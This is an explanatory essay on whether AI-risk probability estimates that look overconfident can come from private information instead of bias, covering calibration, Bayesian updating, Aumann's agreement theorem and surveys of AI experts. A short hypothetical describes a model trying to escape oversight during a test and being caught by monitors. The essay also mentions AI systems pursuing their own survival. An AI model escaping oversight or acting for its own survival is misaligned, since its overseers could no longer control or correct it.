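# When apparent overconfidence about AI risk reflects private information rather than bias

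## What makes an estimate of AI risk overconfident, or only look it?

People who study artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will end in catastrophe, or p(doom), usually meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate this from, so each estimate is a subjective probability, meaning a person's judgement of how likely the event is given what they know.

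Estimates of AI risk vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher.

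It is possible that none of those groups is overconfident. An estimate is overconfident when it is more extreme than its holder's own evidence supports. It only looks overconfident when it seems too extreme to an observer who lacks the holder's evidence that justifies it. Private information is evidence that one person has and another lacks, whether because it is secret, unread or hard to pass on.

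### Calibration, scores and evidence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 70% on a hundred questions is calibrated if about seventy of the events occur. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, write the condition as P(A | p) = p, which means that when the forecast is p, the event A happens a share p of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who said 30% every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

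The Brier score also rewards telling rainy days from dry ones. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The forecaster who says 30% every morning averages 0.21, while one who always knew the next day's weather would score 0.

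A prior is a person's probability for a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, so the prior that it has two heads is 1/2, or odds of 1 to 1. The coin is tossed and lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 1 and the posterior is 2/3. A second heads doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, for a posterior of 4/5.

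Suppose two people each report 2/3 after watching one flip. Their joint evidence still supports only 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but it supports 4/5 if they watched different flips. An outsider can't tell which is the case from the two numbers alone, so an outsider who wants to learn from a forecast has to ask what evidence it is based on.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people, as when a student thinks hers was the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of an answer, whatever the answer is. Researchers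 measure it by asking people to estimate a figure, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. Fewer than half of such ranges contain the true figure.

A forecaster of AI risk can make all three errors. She can overrate her past predictions, wrongly think she understands the arguments better than her critics do, or state a probability closer to 0% or 100% than her evidence warrants. Only the last error is overconfidence in the sense defined above, and a forecaster who is modest about her abilities can still make it.

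An optimist can be overconfident too. Depending on the prior, a 0.1% estimate can require stronger evidence than a 90% one, even though it sounds more cautious, perhaps because it predicts that nothing dramatic will happen. Someone with a prior of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) needs evidence 81 times likelier in a world with a catastrophe than in one without to reach 90% (9 to 1). To reach 0.1% (1 to 999), she needs evidence 111 times likelier in a world without a catastrophe than in one with it. From a prior of 1%, the low estimate is much easier to reach, requiring a ratio of about 10, compared with 891 for the 90% estimate.

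### The two-coin example

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how a calibrated forecast can look reckless. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone who has seen neither toss says 25%, since two heads is one of four equally likely results. Another forecaster sees the first toss before she answers. She says 0% if it was tails, because two heads are then impossible, and 50% if it was heads, because the result then depends only on the second toss.

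Both forecasters are calibrated, though her 0% looks absurd to an onlooker who doesn't know that she saw the toss, because nobody should be certain about a fair coin. Over many rounds, two heads come up a quarter of the time when he says 25%, never when she says 0%, and half the time when she says 50%. She is also the better forecaster, with an average Brier score of 0.125 to his 0.1875. The difference, 0.0625, is exactly the variance of her forecasts around 25%, because all of a calibrated forecaster's movement away from the base rate reflects information.

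Her answers, half of them 0% and half 50%, average 25%, which was her prior. Before the evidence arrives, any rational forecaster's expected posterior equals her prior. If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she would have reason to raise it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that this is the only restriction rationality places on the distribution of posteriors. In their example, a judge starts at a 30% probability of guilt, and a prosecutor designs an investigation that will leave her at either 0% or 50%. The result that clears the defendant must then have a 40% chance and the incriminating one a 60% chance, because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

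The rule permits extreme estimates but limits how often they can arise. If a person starts at 5%, she can encounter evidence that raises her estimate to 50% at most one time in ten, and that often only if her estimate drops to zero the other nine times. She should therefore expect large alarming updates to be rare and small reassuring ones to be common.

The average is taken over the evidence that might have turned up, though, not over the people who hold it. If a whole room watched the first toss land heads, everyone in it says 50% and nobody says 0%. Similarly, a company's staff may all give a high figure because they have seen the same evidence or because they share the same bias, and we can't tell which from the average of their estimates.

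### Where a gap between two estimates can come from

Private information is one explanation among several, and more than one can apply to the same pair of people.

- They have different evidence, like the two forecasters in the coin game.
- They have different priors. Lohn notes that the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent beings driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly. Many theories of disagreement rule this source out by assuming a common prior, meaning that two people with the same evidence would hold the same probability.
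- They read the same evidence differently. Two people can follow one campaign speech, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar point out, and one attends to the content while the other watches the audience. Their framework counts this as a difference in information, since each forecaster has used a different part of what was there.
- One of them is biased, which means that her errors lean in one direction across many forecasts. In the coin game, a forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% where the right answer is 25%.
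- One of them is noisy: her forecasts vary for reasons that have no relation to the outcome. In the coin game this is someone who sees the result of an unrelated toss and takes it for the first of the two.
- They understand the question differently. By "doom" some people mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, as Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, observes.

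Misunderstandings are the easiest of these to clear up, and they are also easy to make. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". A few lines later she restates this as a forecast for 2030, which cuts ten years to about four. Even when the date and the event are fixed, people may be answering different questions. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If asked how sure you can be that a star comes up, you could say one in six, because you know of one star. If asked how likely it is, you could say one in three, based on the faces you have seen. If asked whether it could happen, you could say up to four in six, because all the hidden faces might have stars. An expert who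 says "25%" might be answering any of these questions.

Still, wording probably explains only a small part of the spread. The 2023 survey randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question, and each version produced a median of either 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. That twofold difference is far smaller than the 250-fold spread. However, random assignment could not control how each respondent interpreted a word like "disempowerment".

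Noise in these estimates is easy to underrate. When Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, five times at each setting, only about half of the variation in single answers came from differences between the models and their settings. The rest came from variation between runs. Nobody has run the same test on the 1,321 researchers. But Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Guesses of that kind could easily change from one day to the next.

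Bias is hardest to distinguish from an unusual prior. The forecaster who believes a coin lands heads 60% of the time doesn't feel biased, and she reasons correctly from that belief. A few hundred tosses would show that she is wrong, but someone who bases an estimate of AI risk on the extinction of less intelligent species, or on the slowness of past technological change, has no similar set of repeated trials to test it against.

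### Three kinds of private information

Most people think of secret facts first. An employee of an AI company may have seen test results, incident reports or an unreleased model. Shendruk complains that the Anthropic researcher's 10% sounds "like he knows something we don't". She thinks this impression is false and that no data support the figure. Readers of his post can't check, because the figure would look the same with or without secret evidence behind it.

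Some of the information behind a confident estimate is published but unknown to the people judging it. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the debate as having layers, starting with the objections that first come to mind, then the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. Until recently, he says, his own arguments against worrying came from the first layer. His main one, which he put to the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a three-hour recorded conversation in January 2025, was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects that one reason was that his arguments offered little to someone who already knew the replies. A confident estimate based on those replies was bound to look stranger to him at that time than it was.

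He also admits that he had put off the reading, partly because he feared he might come to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. That fear is consistent with the rule about averages, so long as he thought the reading might also lower his estimate. A person who firmly expects a book to raise his estimate should either raise it before reading or suspect that the book will persuade him by something other than evidence. Having read more doesn't make a person right either, since a reader who has studied only one side's replies has a lopsided sample of the arguments.

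The remaining kind is know-how that is hard to state. An engineer who has trained models for years may have a sense of which problems can be solved with effort and which keep coming back, but be unable to list the cases that taught her. She can't share this as she could a document. Even when she tries, some of it is lost, because turning a vague private hunch into a percentage adds noise, as Satopää and colleagues note in the 2021 paper. Her estimate can therefore be both informed and noisy, and other people will find it very hard to distinguish from an unfounded gut feeling.

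### Why a single event cannot show who was calibrated

An outsider could eventually tell these forecasters apart in the coin game, but only over repeated rounds. The forecaster who is misled by an unrelated toss says 0% half the time and 50% half the time, just like the one who saw the real first toss. In a single round where both say 50%, they get the same score however the coins land. But two heads never come up when the informed forecaster says 0%, and they come up one time in four when the misled forecaster does. After ten forecasts of 0%, the misled forecaster has only about a 6% chance of never having been proved wrong.

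An AI catastrophe would be a single event, and Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias for one event "difficult, arguably impossible". Lohn makes the related point that existential risks have no history of repeated events, so ignorance accounts for more of the uncertainty than chance does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that they roughly agreed on the typical harm from AI but sharply disagreed on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, for which there are few base rates to calibrate against.

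Waiting until 2100 would help little if no catastrophe occurs, because survival is only weak evidence for the sceptics' 0.1% over the concerned group's 25%. The sceptics would get the better Brier score, almost 0 (which is perfect) against 0.0625. But survival has a probability of 99.9% on their estimate and 75% on the concerned group's, so it should shift the odds between the two by a factor of only 1.33 (0.999 divided by 0.75). Against someone who had said 90%, the factor would be about 10. Even then, a calibrated forecaster's 90% predictions fail one time in ten, and this could have been one of those failures.

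## Can most of a group rationally think they know better?

In 1981 the psychologist Svenson asked drivers to rank themselves against the other people in the room, and 77% of his Swedish subjects said they were safer than the median driver. Psychologists have often taken such answers as proof of overconfidence, because only half of a group can be in its top half. By the same reasoning, if most people in both camps on AI risk think they understand it better than the average expert, some of them must be overconfident.

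If most people in a group rate themselves above the median, it doesn't follow that they are irrational. The economists Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that rational people would often rate themselves this way. Some would turn out to be below the median, but none would have claimed more than their own evidence supported.

### Drivers without an accident

*Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), the working paper behind that article, opens with a large population of drivers split equally among three skill levels. Over some period, the chance of causing an accident is 4/5 for a low-skilled driver, 2/5 for a medium-skilled driver and zero for a high-skilled driver. The drivers all know these figures but not their own skill level.

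In a typical group of fifteen drivers, five are at each skill level. At the end of the period, all five high-skilled drivers, three medium-skilled drivers and one low-skilled driver have a clean record. A driver with a clean record knows only that she is one of these nine. She should therefore assign a probability of 5/9 to being high-skilled, 3/9 to being medium-skilled and 1/9 to being low-skilled. She is more likely than not in the top third, and her expected chance of an accident is 2/9, compared with 2/5 for the whole population. Nine drivers in fifteen are in her position, so 3/5 of drivers rationally rank themselves above average.

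The drivers' beliefs also match the true distribution of skill. Nine drivers each have a 5/9 chance of being high-skilled, which accounts for all five high-skilled drivers. The six who had accidents know they are not high-skilled, and should assign probability 1/3 to being medium-skilled and 2/3 to being low-skilled. That makes 9 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 5 medium-skilled drivers and 9 × 1/9 + 6 × 2/3 = 5 low-skilled ones. Beliefs across the population therefore average to 1/3 for each level, which follows the rule that posteriors average to the prior. The rule holds across people here because each driver has her own accident record, whereas everyone in the room that watched a single coin toss had the same evidence.

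### What a rational group can and cannot believe

The same reasoning sets a limit. Suppose a share x of a large group each think they have at least a probability q of being in the top y of the group. If they are rational, a share of at least qx must actually be in the top y, so qx can't exceed y. The drivers with clean records are exactly at the limit, since 3/5 × 5/9 = 1/3.

Nearly everyone in a group can rationally think they are probably in the top half. In a group of 100, 98 people could each give themselves a 51% chance, because those chances add up to 49.98, just under the 50 places available. This requires them to be unsure of their skill, because if everyone knew their own level for certain, no more than half could place themselves above the median.

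Overconfidence is easier to detect when people claim a higher rank. At most 60% of a group can rationally think they are more likely than not in the top 30%, and at most 40% can rationally think so about the top 20%. Benoît and Dubra apply this reasoning to Svenson's data. They find that 65.7% of his Swedish drivers placed themselves in the safest 40%, which is within the limit of 80%. But 46% of his American drivers placed themselves in the top 20% for skill, which is six points above the limit of 40%.

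Even that excess depends on people having meant "more likely than not" when they ranked themselves. They may have meant that their expected skill was higher, which allows much more extreme results. Suppose one driver in 200 is terrible, one in 200 is superb and the rest are identical. Everyone who has ruled out being terrible still has a small chance of being superb, so their expected skill is slightly above the ordinary level. So 99.5% of drivers can correctly say that their expected skill exceeds the actual skill of 99.5% of drivers.

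A researcher therefore needs probabilities, or bets that reveal them, to detect true overconfidence. A group is overconfident if too many members are too sure they rank high, or if too few of the confident members actually do. It is also overconfident if members' stated chances of being in the top half average more than 50%.

### Experiments that could detect overconfidence

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, applied these tests in two experiments, which their 2013 working paper describes in full. In one, 129 people saw sample questions from an easy quiz of maths and logic puzzles. Before taking the quiz, they chose whether to bet $10 prizes on their own score or on the draw of a poker chip.

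Given a choice between a draw with a 50% chance of winning and a bet that they would score in the top half, 74% of participants chose the bet. A rational group could do this, even though it looks overconfident. Many participants weren't very sure of themselves, and 22% of those who had bet on their score switched to the draw when its chance of winning rose to 60%. Overall, 64.3% chose to bet on a top-half score over the 60% draw, well under the 83.3% maximum for a rational group. When the choice was between a 50% draw and a bet on scoring in the top 30%, 51.9% chose the bet, and the maximum was 60%.

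When Benoît and colleagues checked the scores, only 32.8% of those who bet on reaching the top 30% had done so. If the group was rational, at least half should have, and a rational group would do this badly less than 1% of the time. Of people picked at random, 30% would reach the top 30%, so the bets contained almost no information about who would do well.

In the other experiment, 74 students took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their probability of finishing in the top half on the real one. The payment rule made an honest answer the most profitable. The students' answers averaged 67.2%. A rational group would have averaged 50%, or at most 52% because the menu offered only even numbers. The 31 students with perfect practice scores were accurate on average, giving themselves a 71% chance, and 71% succeeded. The 36 students who got three or four practice questions right were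 almost as confident, at just under 70%, but only about 39% of them made the top half.

These results are good evidence of overconfidence on easy quizzes, but exaggerating by 30 percentage points cost a student less than 54 cents in the second experiment, and people may enjoy backing themselves or want to look capable. Benoît and colleagues therefore conclude only that the data don't fit rational people "who care only about money". An earlier paper with almost the same title, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), reported a single experiment that could not rule out rationality. Difficulty also matters, because Moore and Healy found that people tend to place themselves too low on hard tasks, and forecasting the future of AI is harder than these quizzes.

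In *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) tested three explanations for overconfidence on data from 1,016 people. They concluded that the most likely source of overconfident statements was the wish to impress others. If so, people's public estimates of AI risk may reflect what they believe less accurately than their private ones.

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, directly tested whether private information could explain apparent overconfidence. They studied about 230 store managers who compete for a bonus every quarter and learn their rank each time. When the managers predicted their next rank, 48% predicted a higher rank than their past results implied and 21% predicted a lower one. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the rest. Huffman and colleagues then built a model that gave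 the managers whatever private signals would best explain their predictions. Even the best version fitted poorly and required implausible signals. Biased memory explained the predictions better, as managers who remembered their past ranks as better than they were also tended to predict too high.

### How the same evidence can push two groups apart

In a classic 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed the same mixed set of studies to people who believed the death penalty deters crime and people who doubted it. Both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. Many scholars have read such results as proof that people interpret evidence to suit their views. Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that unbiased people would often react the same way.

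In a 1991 study, Plous gave people an article about a real incident in which a false alarm put the United States in a heightened state of readiness for nuclear war. Officials had recognised the mistake within three minutes. Readers who already thought nuclear deterrence made the country safer became more confident of that, and readers who thought the opposite also became more confident in their view. The article described both an alarm system that failed and safeguards that worked, so what it implied about safety depended on the side question of which matters more.

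An example shows how this can happen without bias. Ann and Ben both start at 50% that deterrence is safe. Ann is 80% sure that safeguards matter more than the alarm system, while Ben is 20% sure. If safeguards matter more, a corrected false alarm is twice as likely when deterrence is safe as when it is unsafe. If the alarm system matters more, it is twice as likely when deterrence is unsafe. For Ann, the likelihood ratio of one such incident is (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 1.5, so her probability that deterrence is safe rises to 60%. Ben's falls to 40%. After a second, independent incident of the same kind, Ann is at 68% and Ben at 32%.

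A researcher who met them between the two incidents would see a supporter and an opponent read the same report and then disagree more. Whole groups can do this because earlier incidents have already sorted people by their answer to the side question. If the new evidence depended on an unrelated question, such as how far to trust brain research, some members of each group would move up and others down, and the groups would not separate. Benoît and Dubra also show that experts who know the same evidence and still disagree are especially prone to polarize, because the same side question has sorted all of them.

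Plous's data fit this account. He asked his subjects whether the safeguards or the breakdown mattered more. Those who chose the safeguards moved towards thinking deterrence was safe, while those who chose the breakdown moved towards thinking it was unsafe. But biased readers could produce the same pattern by choosing whichever answer suited their existing view. Benoît and Dubra warn against drawing strong conclusions from experiments that weren't designed to test their theory.

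### Two camps on AI risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of opinion among 111 AI experts. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with very different aims would still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning concepts. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and few of them were safety researchers, so the pattern is tentative.

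If it holds, members of each camp are like the driver with a clean record. An engineer sees that she knows more than her critics about how AI systems work, and a safety researcher sees that he knows more than his critics about the arguments for risk. Each therefore has some reason to think they understand AI risk better than their critics do.

Two sides can both rationally think they probably know better, but the surer they both are, the less often this can happen. Benoît and Dubra consider two firms, one of which has more skilled managers, with even odds on which. Each takes a test that the better firm always passes and the worse firm passes half the time. A firm that passes should be 2/3 confident that it is the better one. Both firms pass half the time, and then each rationally believes it is probably better. For both to be 90% sure, the worse firm would have to pass only one time in nine,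 so both could be that sure at most one time in nine. If two camps are each 90% sure that they understand AI risk better, that is reason to suspect a mistake, though not proof of one.

But neither firm knows the other's result. If each learned that the other had also passed, both should return to even odds. The camps on AI risk have known for years that their opponents are confident too, so this excuse is weaker for them.

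New evidence may not bring the camps into agreement either. Suppose a company reports that its model tried to escape oversight during a test and that the monitors caught it. The report will reassure someone who thinks the main question is whether people can stop a misbehaving system, and alarm someone who thinks it is whether the system would try to escape. On a closely related question, Field found that agreement with the statement "we can always turn off AIs if they behave badly" averaged 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

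### What a survey would have to ask

Field's survey measured familiarity and agreement, so it can show that the camps differ but not that either overrates itself. Showing that a camp overrates itself would require a task with checkable answers, such as forecasts about AI that resolve within a year. Each respondent would privately estimate their probability of scoring in the top half of all respondents, with a reward for accuracy.

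If the answers averaged well over 50% across both camps, some people would be overconfident. The researcher could find out who by comparing each camp's average answer with the share of its members who reached the top half. Suppose the camps are equal in size and both average 70%. If 65% of the first camp and 35% of the second reach the top half, the first was only slightly overconfident, while the second predicted twice its actual success rate. One round might not be enough to tell, because people who rely on the same evidence tend to be right or wrong together.

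Both camps would have to agree beforehand that the task measures understanding. Benoît and colleagues imagine a quiz that people think is a good test of logic but whose scores are arbitrary. People confident in their logic would do no better on it than anyone else, even if their confidence was justified. A safety researcher who did badly at forecasting next year's AI progress could likewise object that such forecasting has little to do with understanding the risk of extinction. Doing well at the task also wouldn't show that a camp's estimate of that risk was right.

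To test for biased reading, researchers would have to ask respondents different questions, and ask them before showing the evidence. For the escape attempt, they would ask whether the attempt or the catch matters more, and what probability of catastrophe the respondent would give if the model tried to escape and if it didn't. Someone who says the catch matters more, and then calls a caught attempt alarming, has changed her standard after seeing the result. Someone who would raise her estimate in both cases has made an error that private information can't justify, because the average of her possible posteriors would exceed her prior.

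## Why would rational people still disagree after comparing estimates?

If two firms have each passed a test, and each learns that the other passed too, both should return to even odds on which is better. Aumann (1976) proved a much more general result in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for a claim if those posteriors are common knowledge between them.

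The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The two people have a common prior.
- Each of them updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence.
- Their posteriors are common knowledge. Both know the two figures, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Aumann notes that this happens if they tell each other their figures and trust each other.

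They don't need to have the same evidence or to show each other any of it.

The proof is short. Suppose the two share a prior, and it is common knowledge that she says 36% and he says 2%. In every situation compatible with that common knowledge, she says 36%, whatever she has seen. Posteriors average to the prior, so someone with the same prior who knew only that one of these situations was real would also have to say 36%. By the same reasoning, his figure would require that person to say 2%. Only one probability can be right given that prior and that knowledge, so the two figures can't differ.

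### Exchanging estimates without exchanging evidence

Suppose an engineer and an economist both start at a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. The engineer sees confidential test results that are five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so her odds become 5 to 9, or 36%. The economist finds separate evidence that is five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, so his odds become 1 to 45, or 2%.

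They then tell each other their figures. He knows she started at odds of 1 to 9, so he can work out that her evidence had a ratio of 5. He multiplies his own odds by 5 and returns to 10%. She works out his ratio of 1/5 in the same way and also returns to 10%.

If the economist had no evidence, he would say 10% and she would learn nothing from it. She should stay at 36%, and he should adopt her estimate rather than average the two, because hers already reflects everything either of them knows.

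The engineer never had to describe the test results. As long as the economist believes that 36% is her honest estimate, he can infer all he needs to know about them from that number.

When two people compare estimates, the listener asks what the speaker must have seen to say that number. A LessWrong forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 paper by the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, contrasts this process with a marketplace where people bid until they meet in the middle. Comparing estimates can instead move both people in the same direction. If the economist's evidence in the example had also had a ratio of 5, both people would have said 36%, and both would have moved to 74% after hearing each other.

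The shared prior matters as much as the two announced estimates. Suppose the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% reflect separate evidence. The groups should then converge on 0.3% if both had started at 10%, but on about 3% if both had started at 1%.

### Why agreement can take several rounds

The engineer and the economist needed only one exchange because each could work out the other's likelihood ratio exactly. Other cases take longer. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recount their 1982 proof that two rational people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates must eventually agree if the number of possible situations is finite.

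A game adapted from an example of Aumann's shows how this works. A prize is in one of four boxes, and two players, Clara and David, estimate the probability that it is in box 1 or box 4. Clara learns whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two. David learns only whether it is in box 4. The prize is in box 1, so Clara says 1/2 and David, who has ruled out box 4, says 1/3.

David learns nothing from Clara's 1/2, because she would have said it wherever the prize was. David's 1/3 rules out box 4, which Clara had already ruled out, so she says 1/2 again. David can now rule out box 3. If the prize were there, Clara would have known from the start that it was in box 3 or 4, and once his answer ruled out box 4, she would have said 0. The prize must therefore be in box 1 or 2, so he changes his estimate to 1/2.

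Someone who keeps repeating the same estimate may still be giving information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that a stand-off can last for any number of rounds and then end suddenly. In one of their examples, one person says 3/4 and the other says 1/4, both repeat their numbers, and the second person agrees after the first says 3/4 once more. An expert who has all the relevant evidence never changes their estimate. Any finite series of announcements could come from two rational people, unless one of them says 0% or 100% and the other doesn't agree at once. A transcript of a deadlocked debate about AI therefore can't by itself prove that either side is irrational.

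Long deadlocks should be rare, though. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. On any topic, two Bayesians who exchange about a thousand bits, the size of a short text message, have less than a 10% chance of still disagreeing by more than 10%.

Cowen and Hanson also describe a pattern that an observer can check over many conversations. A rational speaker can't publicly predict which way the other person's reply will differ, on average, from what she just said. Suppose the engineer speaks first and says 36%, and the economist's evidence must have a ratio of either 5 or 1/5. He will reply with 74% or 10%, and she gives those replies chances of about 40% and 60%, so the average reply she expects is 36%, the same as her own estimate. Real arguments are much more predictable. If John says that a car is six years old and Mary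 says three, Mary can usually tell that John's next figure will be above three. That suggests he isn't making full use of what her answer tells him.

### What a bare number can leave out

A probability doesn't always show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone who sees one toss land heads should put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and someone who sees one tails should put it at 1/3. If each knows that the other saw a single toss, both move to 1/2. But a person who sees three heads and one tail also arrives at 2/3, and one who sees three tails and one head also arrives at 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses. They would still agree after more rounds of comparing estimates.

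Overlapping evidence causes a similar problem, because two people who report the same figure may be relying on the same evidence. In the LessWrong review's example, two people are each 90% confident that a coin favours heads, but neither knows whether they saw the same flip. When the second person hears the first person's estimate, they should move to about 94%, which is between the 90% that one shared flip would support and the 99% that two separate flips would support.

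In rare cases people can agree and still miss what their combined evidence shows. The review describes two people who each roll a fair die in private. Each puts the chance that the dice match at 1/6, whatever they rolled, so they learn nothing by exchanging estimates. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the dice match.

An insider who can't disclose her evidence can reduce these problems by saying roughly how much of it she has and whether her colleagues have seen the same evidence.

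### Does lasting disagreement show that people aren't seeking the truth?

Cowen and Hanson think that disagreement that persists after people compare estimates usually reflects bias. They call a disagreement honest if the two people respect each other's relevant abilities and take each other's stated opinions as best estimates of the truth. In their example, John and Mary both see a car speeding away, and he thinks it was an old tan Ford while she thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary knows that either of them could be mistaken, so she has no good reason to trust her own glimpse more just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, John should trust her glimpse more too. If they can't agree on who has better eyesight, they should combine what they know about that as well.

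Cowen and Hanson argue that Aumann's result survives when most of its assumptions are relaxed, in reply to the objection that they are too strong to apply to real people. John and Mary don't need to know each other's exact figures, as long as they are mutually aware of whose is higher. A small doubt about whether they understood each other permits only a small gap between their estimates. They can also have many biases, as long as some part of each mind corrects for them, as an honest chief executive might correct for unreliable reports from staff.

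The result doesn't hold without the common prior. Cowen and Hanson suggest that the priors behind most disagreements are self-favouring, meaning that each person assumes she reasons better than others before she has any evidence of it. A driver with a clean record has evidence for her high opinion of herself, but the people Cowen and Hanson describe would think as highly of themselves without the record. Cowen and Hanson call this "dishonest" because people criticise the same habit in others and so break a standard they uphold, not because they are lying.

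Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare honest truth-seekers must be. If one person in ten thousand met their standard, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should have recognised each other and stopped having such disagreements. They know of no such pairs, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships. They call the calculation crude, and it relies on their impression that such pairs don't exist rather than on a survey.

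### Can rational people start from different priors?

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have personal tastes but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. He also uses Aumann's theorem to argue against the common prior. The theorem implies that rational people with shared priors could never publicly disagree, but apparently rational people do so all the time, so a theory that assumes common priors will miss something important about the world. Aumann anticipated this argument but didn't think it conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

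In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman (2014) finds a gap in Morris's argument. Besides a shared prior, Aumann's proof requires common knowledge of which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that they update only on truths, and that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these conditions can allow a lasting disagreement, so scientists who still disagree after decades of discussion could have the same prior and be rational.

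People with different priors should still update on each other's estimates. Suppose the economist had started at 1% instead of 10%, and the engineer knew this. His evidence would have taken him to 0.2%. After exchanging figures, she should return to 10% and he to 1%. The ratio between their odds would fall from 275 to 11, which is the ratio they started with. If they stayed at 36% and 0.2%, their priors would explain only a small part of the gap.

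Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that people with different priors must also disagree about where their priors came from. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If one of them thinks that the chance of their priors being swapped didn't depend on the size of the universe, she has no reason to prefer her own. To keep it, she must believe that the way she got her prior made it more likely to be accurate than the other astronomer's. Genes for optimism can't justify that belief, because a person's chance of inheriting them doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

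If a researcher thinks she would be sceptical of AI risk if she had happened to join a different department, and her choice of department had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, she should put less trust in whatever part of her estimate came from the department. This doesn't apply to evidence she found there, because she can show others how much it should count.

A critic quoted in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* objects that a person can accept that he would have had worse beliefs if he had been born in the Dark Ages, and conclude only that he would then have been mistaken. Hanson concedes that such a person fails his pre-rationality condition, but replies that he was trying to show that people who all believe that none of them is crazy can't agree to disagree. Someone can still avoid this conclusion by holding that the other side's upbringing or training went wrong,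 but then she needs some evidence that hers went better.

### When people are unsure what the evidence means

Rational people who start with different priors can still disagree after seeing unlimited shared evidence. Standard theorems show that they will eventually agree, but these theorems assume that people know how likely each piece of evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a tiny amount of doubt about these likelihoods can be enough to prevent agreement.

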